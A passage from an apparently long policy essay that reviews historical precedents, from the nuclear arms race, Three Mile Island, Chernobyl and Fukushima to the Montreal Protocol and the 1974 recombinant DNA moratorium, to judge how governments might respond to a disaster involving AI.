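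American officials misjudged Soviet progress after both shocks, and better information might have slowed the arms races. In 1946 they thought the Soviet Union was far behind, so they saw little risk in a race. After Sputnik they feared it was far ahead, which made racing seem urgent. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by the following year satellite photographs had shown that it had very few long-range missiles.

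In 1946 the United States had a detailed plan for nuclear control, written by people who understood the technology, but the American and Soviet governments did not trust each other enough to take its first step. In 1957 the domestic response to Sputnik included no plan for limiting rockets. Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet premier in January 1958 proposing that both countries use outer space only for peaceful purposes, but his letter proposed no international authority or timetable, and the legislation moving through Congress concerned budgets. A tally of warning shots would count both cases as failures of restraint, though more trust could have helped only in the first. In the second, a plan would have had to persuade Americans who thought their country had too few rockets. The two governments finally agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, but they gave up little, because by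 then each could reach the other with missiles launched from the ground.

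## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl: two accidents with different consequences

Hiroshima and Sputnik made governments want more of the technology that had alarmed them. Accidents at nuclear power stations are thought to have had the opposite effect, which is why lc compared an AI disaster to Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979. The Soviet accident at Chernobyl seven years later did far more harm, and governments adopted two treaties within five months of it. Both accidents changed the industry, but American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, and the treaties adopted after Chernobyl put no limits on reactors.

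### A stuck valve in Pennsylvania

On 28 March 1979, at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant, a pump that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel went on producing heat. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left a valve closed, so no water got through for eight minutes. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. Nothing on the control panel showed this, so the operators did not realise they were losing water, and they turned off pumps that were still cooling the fuel. About half the core had melted by the time engineers arrived and found the open valve.

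At Three Mile Island, the steel vessel around the core held, and little radioactivity escaped. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) gives an estimated dose of 0.08 millisieverts for people within 16 kilometres, about a twenty-fifth of what a European receives from natural sources in a year. It also reports that no study has found an effect on cancer or infant mortality. About 140,000 people left the area anyway. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and its cover-up, had opened 12 days before the accident.

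The same kind of valve had stuck at another plant, Davis-Besse, 18 months earlier. Engineers had asked for all similar plants to be warned, but their request got lost in the bureaucracy. Part of the response to Three Mile Island was meant to stop this from happening again. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, and its report led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, to reform operator training, emergency planning and the design of controls. In December 1979 the industry set up and paid for its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO wrote operating standards, inspected plants and let the companies compare their results, so the weaker ones came under pressure from the rest.

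Other governments studied the Three Mile Island accident without proposing a treaty. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and in 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began sending teams to review plants, but only at the host country's request. The Option Space, a newsletter that examines past disasters as precedents for AI, says no treaty was proposed because the harm stayed inside the United States and Americans could fix the faults themselves. The strongest political reaction abroad was in Sweden, where a referendum led to a decision to phase out nuclear power by 2010, though about two thirds of the country's plants were still running at the end of that year.

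### American reactor orders before and after 1979

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* counts all the reactors that American utilities and government agencies ordered, and all the orders they later cancelled:

| Year | New orders | Cancelled orders | Reactors operable at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
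| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 81 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 87 |

Utilities ordered an average of 32 reactors a year from 1971 to 1974, a little over 3 a year from 1975 to 1978, and none for at least 25 years after that. So about nine tenths of the fall came before the Three Mile Island accident. If utilities had kept ordering at the 1975–78 rate, they would have ordered about 33 more reactors by the end of 1988. They might not have finished any of them, because they cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

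The accident could still have mattered a great deal if orders had been about to recover. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...*, give several reasons to doubt that. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by the end of the decade growth had slowed to about 3%. Utilities like to have 15–20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which is ruinous for a project that takes a decade to earn anything. A 1978 law also began to create competitive markets in which investors, instead of customers, paid when a plant went over budget. A history of the industry published in 1978, the year before the accident, already had the subtitle *How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved*.

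Cancellations are harder to interpret. Utilities cancelled 53 orders before 1979 and 71 from 1979 on. (Csereklyei repeats an estimate of nearly 100 after the accident, which is too high by this count.) Annual cancellations rose only slightly, from about 9 in 1974–1978 to 10 in 1979–1984, but by 1979 there were fewer unfinished reactors left to cancel. As a share of the reactors on order that did not yet have a full operating licence, annual cancellations rose from about 6% to about 11%. If the share had stayed at 6%, utilities would have cancelled about 37 orders from 1979 to 1984, rather than 60. The accident may explain some of the 23 extra cancellations, but interest rates and the second oil shock, which also came in 1979, must explain some too.

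The accident probably had its clearest effect on plants that were already half built. Koomey and Hultman found that construction times rose sharply for reactors begun in 1973 and peaked for those begun in 1974. They suggest that by 1979 these reactors were far enough along that new safety rules meant expensive alterations. The rules did raise costs, as lc thought, but costs were already rising quickly. Reactors also became slower and more expensive to build in France, Germany and Britain, which had had no comparable accident. Koomey and Hultman conclude that the other causes together did more than Three Mile Island to prevent new orders. The accident seems to have ended a market that had nearly disappeared, and to have made some existing projects fail that might have survived.

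### Chernobyl and the two conventions

The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, began with a safety test. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need up to 50 seconds to start, and engineers wanted to know whether the turbines, still spinning, could run the cooling pumps until then. On 25 April 1986 the operators reduced the reactor to half power and kept it there for most of the day because the utility in Kiev needed the electricity. Meanwhile xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. When the operators lowered the power again that night, it collapsed to about 30 megawatts. The design was known to be unstable below 700 megawatts, so they should have stopped. Instead they pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise the power and overrode the automatic shutdown.

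In most reactors the cooling water also helps sustain the chain reaction, so the reaction slows if the water boils away. In this Soviet design, called the RBMK, graphite helped sustain the reaction instead and the water mainly absorbed neutrons, so boiling made the reaction speed up. Shortly after the test began, the water boiled and the power surged. The operators pressed the emergency button, but the control rods had graphite ends, which briefly added to the reaction as they went in. Soviet engineers had known about this fault since 1983. Two explosions blew the reactor open, and the graphite burned for about ten days. The reactor had no containment building, because one tall enough would have doubled the plant's cost.

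According to Csereklyei, 2 people died in the Chernobyl explosion and 56 from very high doses of radiation. The accident may also have caused up to 4,000 cases of thyroid cancer, which patients usually survive. The World Health Organization expected about 2,200 deaths from radiation among the 200,000 clean-up workers. Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people in the first weeks and resettled some 200,000 more in later years. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* puts the area too contaminated to live in at 3,110 square kilometres. Most of the fallout landed in Belarus, but rain also brought it down on Scandinavia, the Alps, Wales and Scotland. Britain restricted products from nearly 10,000 farms, some of them until 2012.

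The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents about the Chernobyl accident. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden noticed abnormally high radiation. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed for an explanation. It played down the severity at first and gave a full account to the IAEA in late August.

In September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions. Under the Convention on Early Notification, a country that has a nuclear accident must promptly tell the IAEA and any country that the radioactive release might reach. The Convention on Assistance sets out how a country can ask others for help. Those countries must quickly say whether they can provide it, but they may refuse. Neither convention covers how countries design, build or operate reactors. If both had been in force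 that April, the Soviet Union would have had to warn Sweden, but it could still have run the same test on the same reactor. Governments adopted a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations only in 1994, and it contains general duties instead of technical standards.

The Option Space attributes the speed mainly to the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, both blocs trusted the agency's experts, and its staff included people who understood reactors and people who could draft a treaty. It is hard to think of another body that could have done the job. Vetoes could have blocked action in the UN Security Council, the General Assembly had little nuclear expertise, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members were mostly Western economies, excluded the Soviet Union. To create a new forum, governments would first have had to agree on who would convene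 it. Even the treaty banning landmines, famous for its quick negotiation, took 14 months.

This explanation is convincing but incomplete, because the conventions were also easy to accept. Any country with neighbours gains from prompt warning, and a duty to warn requires nothing of a government until there is an accident. A treaty on reactor design would have forced some governments to close or rebuild their power stations, and the IAEA's lawyers could not have secured agreement on that quickly. The case therefore shows that an existing agency can speed up a modest agreement, but it is weaker evidence about agreements that require countries to give something up.

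The most important safety changes came from outside the conventions. Engineers added more neutron absorbers and faster shutdown systems to the remaining RBMK reactors and set a minimum power level for continuous operation. Three Mile Island had led to the creation of INPO, though not to a treaty. After Chernobyl, plant operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which copied INPO's peer reviews and sharing of performance data.

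### How much construction Chernobyl prevented

The most ambitious attempt to measure Chernobyl's effect is by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary draft. They collected annual data on the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant and estimated the equation

growth in operating reactors = β × (after Chernobyl) + a constant for each country + controls + error,

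where "after Chernobyl" is 0 before the accident and 1 afterwards. In the simplest version β is −0.30, meaning that the average country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year after the accident than before it. The fall was 0.7 a year in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, and there was none in the other 19. Makarin and colleagues then multiply 0.301 by 34 countries and 38 years, and conclude that Chernobyl cost the world 389 reactors.

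This is a very large number, since only 363 reactors were operating in 1985. It also depends on the choice of controls. When Makarin and colleagues control for national income, β becomes −0.68, and when they control for each country's own trend, it becomes −0.61. The same multiplication would give about 880 and 790 missing reactors, respectively.

The main problem is that Chernobyl affected every country in the same year, so the equation has no unaffected group for comparison. Its estimate of the accident's effect therefore includes the effects of everything else that made reactors less attractive after 1986, such as cheap oil. Measuring growth in the number of operating reactors adds to the problem. Reactors start operating many years after they are ordered, so a fall in growth in the late 1980s partly reflects decisions from the 1970s. BMK, the Austrian climate ministry, says construction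 starts worldwide peaked at 44 in 1976, a decade before Chernobyl. The number of reactors under construction peaked in 1979, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group.

In the United States, the lag between ordering a reactor and opening it makes the effect of each accident easy to misjudge. Makarin and colleagues extend the earlier trend in operating reactors and find that the country ended up with 173 fewer reactors after Chernobyl than the trend predicted, although nobody there had ordered one since 1978. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), which discusses an earlier presentation of the paper, infers from the same trend that Chernobyl ended American construction and that Three Mile Island had very little effect on it. But the reactors that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered before 1974. The number of operable reactors rose to 112 in 1990 and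 then stopped rising because hardly any were left to finish.

Construction starts are a better measure, and Csereklyei used them in a study of 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She found that Chernobyl reduced starts worldwide and that Three Mile Island did not. In some regions Chernobyl's effect wore off after ten to thirty years. Her data omit plants that utilities abandoned during construction after Three Mile Island. This lowers the count of American starts before 1979 and may hide some of that accident's effect. She also cites a 2012 study by Fuhrmann that found significant effects for both accidents. There is reasonable evidence that Chernobyl reduced construction, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much.

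Makarin and colleagues are more persuasive about who benefited from the alarm. After Chernobyl, American coal, oil and gas companies increased their campaign donations by about 40% relative to other companies, though this estimate is imprecise. Members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, especially on close votes, which had not been true before. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began to give more speeches against nuclear energy than their colleagues did, but no more speeches about health in general. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the research, found that the slowdown in democracies was greater where fossil fuel reserves were large, and that it came from longer construction delays. The coal industry had lobbied against nuclear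 power since at least the 1960s, so Chernobyl gave an existing campaign a better argument. No rich, established industry would obviously gain from a halt to AI.

Restricting reactors also caused harm. Countries that built fewer new ones kept old ones running longer, and Makarin and colleagues estimate that after Chernobyl the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to those elsewhere. Older designs are more accident-prone. Coal-fired power stations also went on polluting the air, with an estimated loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. That figure is the 389 missing reactors multiplied by about 816,000 years of life each, so it is no more reliable than the reactor count, and Makarin and colleagues warn against taking it literally. Even if Chernobyl prevented only a tenth as many reactors, the loss would be about 32 million years of life, far more than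 radiation deaths could account for.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and its diesel generators started as planned. About an hour later a tsunami 14 metres high came over the plant's 5.7-metre defences and washed the generators away. Without cooling, three reactors melted down, and hydrogen explosions released radioactive material. The authorities evacuated about 85,000 people within days. Fukushima and Chernobyl are both rated 7 on the international scale of 1 to 7, and Three Mile Island is rated 5. By Csereklyei's figures, though, Fukushima released less than a third as much radioactivity as Chernobyl.

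The IAEA was larger and more experienced when Fukushima happened in 2011 than it had been in 1986, but it produced only a non-binding action plan. Evidently, neither the severity of an accident nor the existence of a capable agency is a good guide to the international response. One likely reason for the weaker response is that Chernobyl had exposed the lack of a rule that nearly every government was willing to accept, and by 2011 that rule existed. Fukushima exposed a badly protected power station, and a binding remedy would have meant letting outsiders decide how a country builds and runs its reactors.

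National responses varied widely. Germany immediately disconnected about 8 gigawatts of older reactors and passed a law to close the rest by 2022. It had a policy ready because it had decided on a phase-out in 2000 and reversed that decision only shortly before the Fukushima accident. The United States and China made few immediate changes. Power Magazine's *What Worldwide Nuclear Growth Slowdown?* reports that 435 reactors were operating worldwide at the end of 2011, after 13 permanent closures that year, and that plans for new ones had barely changed. Public opinion may have changed more than construction plans. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that Chernobyl and Fukushima led people to associate nuclear power with corruption, secrecy and leaving decisions about risk to too few people. In the United States, Gallup found 62% of people in favour of nuclear energy the year before Fukushima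 and 44% in 2016, though other things, such as cheap gas, could have changed their minds over that time.

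## The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Unlike the treaties that followed Chernobyl, which took five months and put no limits on reactors, the Montreal Protocol restricted a technology. Governments signed it in September 1987 to cut the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and later tightened it into a ban. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years before the signing. However, the first restrictions on CFCs came before anyone knew about the hole, and the chief American negotiator denied that the treaty was a response to it, which makes it harder to count the case as a warning shot that worked.

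### A theory and the first bans

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA and cause skin cancer. CFCs seemed harmless because they are non-toxic, do not burn and hardly react with anything. World production of CFCs rose from 150,000 tonnes in 1960 to more than 800,000 in 1974.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that this stability was the problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. Two scientists at the University of Michigan had just worked out what chlorine would do there:

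Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then react with more ozone, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The theory led to restrictions before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. The podcast Your Planet, Your Health describes a consumer boycott of CFCs and connects it with the television comedy *All in the Family*. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere, so the agency did not have to prove harm first. The United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans around the same time. The European Community settled for a 30% cut in aerosol use and a cap on production capacity. Spray cans were the easiest use to restrict because other propellants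 already existed. The use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was again close to its 1974 level.

### From Vienna to Montreal

Governments started negotiating a treaty in 1982 under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and soon deadlocked. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC aerosols, as they had already done. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity like its own, which left its factories room to grow. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore covered only research, monitoring and cooperation. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, notes that the lack of controls disappointed many people. However, the delegates asked UNEP to resume talks on binding controls, with the aim of signing a protocol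 in 1987.

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published ozone measurements from Halley Bay in *Nature*. Ozone above the station in early spring had fallen to about 40% below its level in the 1960s. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation in the later talks, told the US Senate twenty years afterwards that the British team had hesitated to publish such a fantastic result (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). He said American and Japanese satellites had missed the hole because their software rejected readings that far below the models' predictions. Chlorine over Antarctica had slowly risen to three times its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone. Once it passed about 2 parts per billion, ozone began to collapse every spring.

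Formal talks on a protocol opened in December 1986. The United States now proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, and the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union resisted. Company executives often sat on the European delegations, and Benedick says his team once found an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. The proposal also had opponents inside the Reagan administration, who suggested that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. The ridicule that followed eventually led Reagan to confirm the American position himself. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol in Montreal.

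### How the treaty worked

The protocol of 1987 covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Its first targets were modest, and governments soon replaced them with stricter ones. For industrial countries, the limits on consumption of those CFCs, measured against 1986, changed as follows:

| Agreement | Limits on CFC consumption |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 |
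| London, 1990 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut by 1994, complete phase-out by 1996 |

A 50% cut would not have stopped CFCs from building up. The amount in the air changes each year by

E − C/L,

where E is the amount that emissions add, C is the amount already there and L is how long a molecule lasts on average. For CFC-12, one of the commonest, C was roughly 400 parts per trillion in the mid-1980s and L is about 100 years, so natural processes removed about 4 parts per trillion a year. The concentration was rising by about 17 a year, so E must have been about 21. Halving E to 10.5 would still have left a rise of 6.5 a year, and merely stopping the rise would have taken a cut of about 80%. Even that would have been too little for Antarctica. Scientists later concluded that total chlorine, then at 3 parts per billion, had to fall back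 to 2 before the hole would close.

The negotiators had made the treaty easy to tighten. Members could speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the new schedule bound everyone without further ratification. Adding a chemical required an amendment, which each country had to ratify. International expert panels regularly reviewed the science and the available technology, which gave negotiators an agreed basis for each revision. The list grew from 8 chemicals to more than 90. In 2016 the Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm ozone but warm the climate.

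Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect in January 1989, and later rules extended the ban to some products containing CFCs. Without these restrictions, a country could have stayed out and sold CFCs to the countries that had given them up. Instead, a non-member's export market shrank each time another country joined.

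Poorer countries needed a different incentive. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The 1987 text gave developing countries that used little CFC per head ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to switch to other chemicals, and both countries joined within about two years. In November 2026 the treaty's Ozone Secretariat announced $695 million for the fund in 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

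UNEP (2022) reports that the latest full UN scientific assessment confirmed the phase-out of nearly 99% of the banned substances, and by November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat put the figure at 99.5%. The ozone layer recovers much more slowly, because the gases already released last for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives expected recovery dates of 2066 for the Antarctic, 2045 for the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The size of the hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress, since it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, but the Ozone Secretariat ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest since 1979 and attributes its size mainly to unusually strong winds around the pole.

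The treaty also has gaps. It exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these leaks are slowing the recovery, and *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that the leaks and space debris together could delay it by up to ten years. Scientists can check compliance by sampling the air, and they have found more of one by-product, HFC-23, than governments' reports would explain. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

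### DuPont and the substitutes

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone, and it spent the following years arguing that no such evidence existed. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when new regulation no longer seemed likely and customers would not pay more for a replacement. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, accepted the need for international controls, and within days DuPont endorsed limits on worldwide emissions.

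The evidence mostly contradicts the claim that this reversal happened because DuPont already had profitable substitutes and stood to gain from a ban. Writers on warning shots sometimes make this claim, and European producers suspected the same at the time. DuPont knew which compounds were promising, but in 1986 it said it would need about five years to bring them to market, and then only if regulation created demand. Benedick says the 1987 targets were beyond the best technology then available, and that the chemical industry began racing for substitutes after the signing. Four months later, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington. Some users found their own solutions. AT&T, for instance, announced a circuit-board cleaning fluid made from citrus fruit.

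DuPont's behaviour in March 1988 is also hard to explain if it had a profitable replacement ready. Three senators had asked it to honour its earlier promise, and on 4 March its chairman refused, writing that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March a panel of scientists convened by NASA reported that CFCs were destroying ozone, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase them out.

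For most uses other than spray cans, regulation came first and commercial substitutes followed. But DuPont's research did give it reason to expect that it could compete without CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The company also faced the prospect of new limits at home. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, had sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs further, and a settlement required the agency to decide by 1987 whether to do so. If American companies were going to face new limits, they were better off with a treaty that bound their foreign competitors too.

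### What the hole contributed

The usual account is that the hole led to the treaty. IISD writes that the hole's discovery spurred governments to adopt controls, and Sussman, in *Closing the Ozone Hole*, credits the *Nature* paper with starting the wave of concern that led to global action. This account fits the dates. Governments had known about the theory for eleven years and had just failed to agree on any controls at Vienna, yet 28 months after the paper appeared they agreed to halve CFC consumption. In the same period, the American position hardened from a ban on aerosols to a cut of up to 95%.

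Benedick told the Senate that the protocol was preventive action, not a response to harmful events. During the talks, he said, most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that did not fit their models and might have had a natural cause, such as a change in the winds over the pole. His account explains several facts that the usual one does not. The Vienna delegates had already asked for talks on controls, with 1987 as the target, before the paper reporting the hole came out. Britain continued to oppose strong controls even though its own scientists had found the hole. Benedick says that it stopped paying for the Antarctic research for political reasons, and that the American chemical manufacturers' association paid instead. The 1987 cuts were also far too small to close the hole, which suggests that this was not their purpose.

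Benedick has a stake in his version of events, since it credits diplomats with foresight. His evidence is also more about what delegates argued than about what worried the people who instructed them. He himself calls the hole alarming, but he had told his delegation never to overstate the science. They would therefore have avoided relying on the hole however much it frightened them, so we can infer little from their silence about it.

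The dates are not decisive either, because other things changed in 1985 and 1986. About 150 scientists from many countries completed a three-volume assessment of the ozone layer, which gave the negotiating governments common evidence. Measurements showed that atmospheric levels of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in ten years, and the lawsuit against the EPA was moving towards its deadline. Experts interviewed for *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, add that few countries had to agree and that the Cold War was easing. Any of these could have produced a treaty in 1987, though perhaps a weaker one.

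The hole's influence after the signing is much clearer. While delegates were finishing the text in Montreal, a converted spy plane flew through the hole and detected high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO) where ozone was disappearing. The NASA panel's report of March 1988 confirmed that CFCs were responsible and showed that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe and Asia. DuPont gave way nine days later, and within about two years governments had agreed to a full phase-out. Everyone involved had known about the hole since 1985, but in 1988 they learned its cause and that ozone was also being lost over places where most people live. The case is therefore better evidence for the importance of establishing a cause than for the effect of a shocking discovery.

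Cabinet papers and company records from May 1985 to September 1986 would be the best evidence on whether the hole also helped produce the original treaty. If the officials and executives who changed their minds in those months cited Antarctica in private, the hole mattered, whatever delegates said in the talks, but Benedick's account is closer to the truth if they cited the scientific assessment and the lawsuit. Press coverage could provide a weaker test. If public alarm was driving governments, those whose voters read more about the hole should have moved further by 1987. Even good records could not show what governments would have signed if Farman and his colleagues had published two years later. Some agreement was likely, given the Vienna timetable and the EPA's deadline, but a freeze or a 20% cut would have been much easier to negotiate than the 50% cut they accepted.

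## Pauses and a pandemic in biology

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain DNA experiments, which had harmed nobody and whose risks were unknown. In 2012, influenza researchers stopped some of their own work after a public outcry, and in 2014 the American government stopped funding more of it. COVID-19 then killed millions of people, and the United States took more than five years to suspend funding for the kind of research that many people suspect caused it. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky use this record to predict how governments would respond to an AI disaster.

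### A moratorium before any accident

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard of the plan and telephoned Berg to object that escaped bacteria might carry tumour genes into people. Berg put off that part of the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a much easier way to splice genes into plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Many laboratories would soon be able to do the kind of experiment Berg had put off. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 voted to send a letter of concern to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to form a committee.

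In its own letter, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, the committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment voluntarily. One was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins where such strains did not already exist. The other was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. The committee asked colleagues only to think carefully before putting ordinary animal genes into bacteria, and it requested no limits on other research. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. Berg, Boyer and Cohen, who were among the people with most to gain from the technique, all signed.

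The moratorium lasted seven months, with no known breaches. In Britain, the Medical Research Council told its own scientists to observe it. Compliance was fairly easy because few laboratories could do the experiments yet, most of them depended on public grants, and everyone expected the pause to end soon. No company was selling anything made with the technique. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first well-known firm in the field, in 1976.

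### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They disagreed for three days about how dangerous the work was and whether anyone should regulate it. On the last evening, a group of lawyers explained that scientists could be sued if their organisms injured someone, which reportedly made the participants take the risks more seriously. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and nearly all the participants accepted it the next morning.

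The statement ended the moratorium for most experiments and replaced it with a rule that precautions should match the estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as safety cabinets and air filters. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, also argued for biological containment, which means using bacteria weakened so that they cannot survive outside the laboratory. This made agreement easier, because safety would not depend entirely on people avoiding mistakes. The participants still wanted scientists to postpone a few experiments, including those using toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

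NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks, and three levels of biological containment. They prohibited several kinds of experiment, including releasing modified organisms into the environment and growing most of them in volumes above ten litres. NIH could enforce the guidelines only by withdrawing grants. Companies said they would follow them voluntarily. In 1977 Congress considered more than a dozen bills to make such rules binding on everyone, but passed none.

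NIH soon loosened its guidelines substantially, first at the end of 1978 and again in the early 1980s. After that, most experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* needed only simple precautions. In August 2026, just over fifty years after the guidelines first appeared, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and has fewer requirements for low-risk work. According to the comparison NIH (2026) published with the draft, the proposed policy covers unmodified disease agents, toxins and prions, whereas the existing guidelines apply to institutions because of their work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA.

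### What the meeting left out

The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda at Asilomar. They also chose the participants, most of whom hoped to use the technique. A few months later, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments, imposed its own moratorium and appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. The board spent months questioning experts and then recommended letting the research proceed with a few extra safeguards. The outcome was close to what NIH had already decided, which suggests that involving the public earlier would have done the scientists little harm.

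Leaving out military uses was more serious. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing such weapons, came into force a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union was one of its leading parties, and Soviet biologists had attended the meeting, but the Soviet government was already building up a large secret programme that used genetic engineering to try to make better weapons. Berg later defended the narrow agenda by saying that the participants had only a few days and could not have agreed on more. He was probably right, but the guidelines they agreed on were meant to help careful laboratories avoid accidents, and a state that wanted dangerous organisms had no reason to follow them.

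### Whether the danger was real

Some biologists soon decided that the moratorium had been a mistake. James Watson, who shared a Nobel prize for the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, became one of the most scornful critics of the rules. He and others pointed out that nobody had shown that any of the imagined dangers existed. But the biochemist Erwin Chargaff argued in 1976 that a new form of life cannot be recalled once it has spread, so ignorance was a reason for more caution.

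Most of the later evidence supported the critics. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain, after decades in flasks, could not be turned into an epidemic disease by accident. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then tested one of the original fears. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the DNA far less infectious in this form than as an ordinary virus. Biologists also discovered in 1977 that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium that picked up raw animal DNA would seldom make a working protein from it.

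No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA since. The strict rules may have been the reason for the safe record while they were in force, so that record is weak evidence that they were stricter than necessary. The safe record after NIH relaxed them is better evidence. This doesn't mean the pause was unreasonable in 1974, when nobody had done tests like Rowe and Martin's. They did theirs in a maximum-containment laboratory because the danger was still in dispute.

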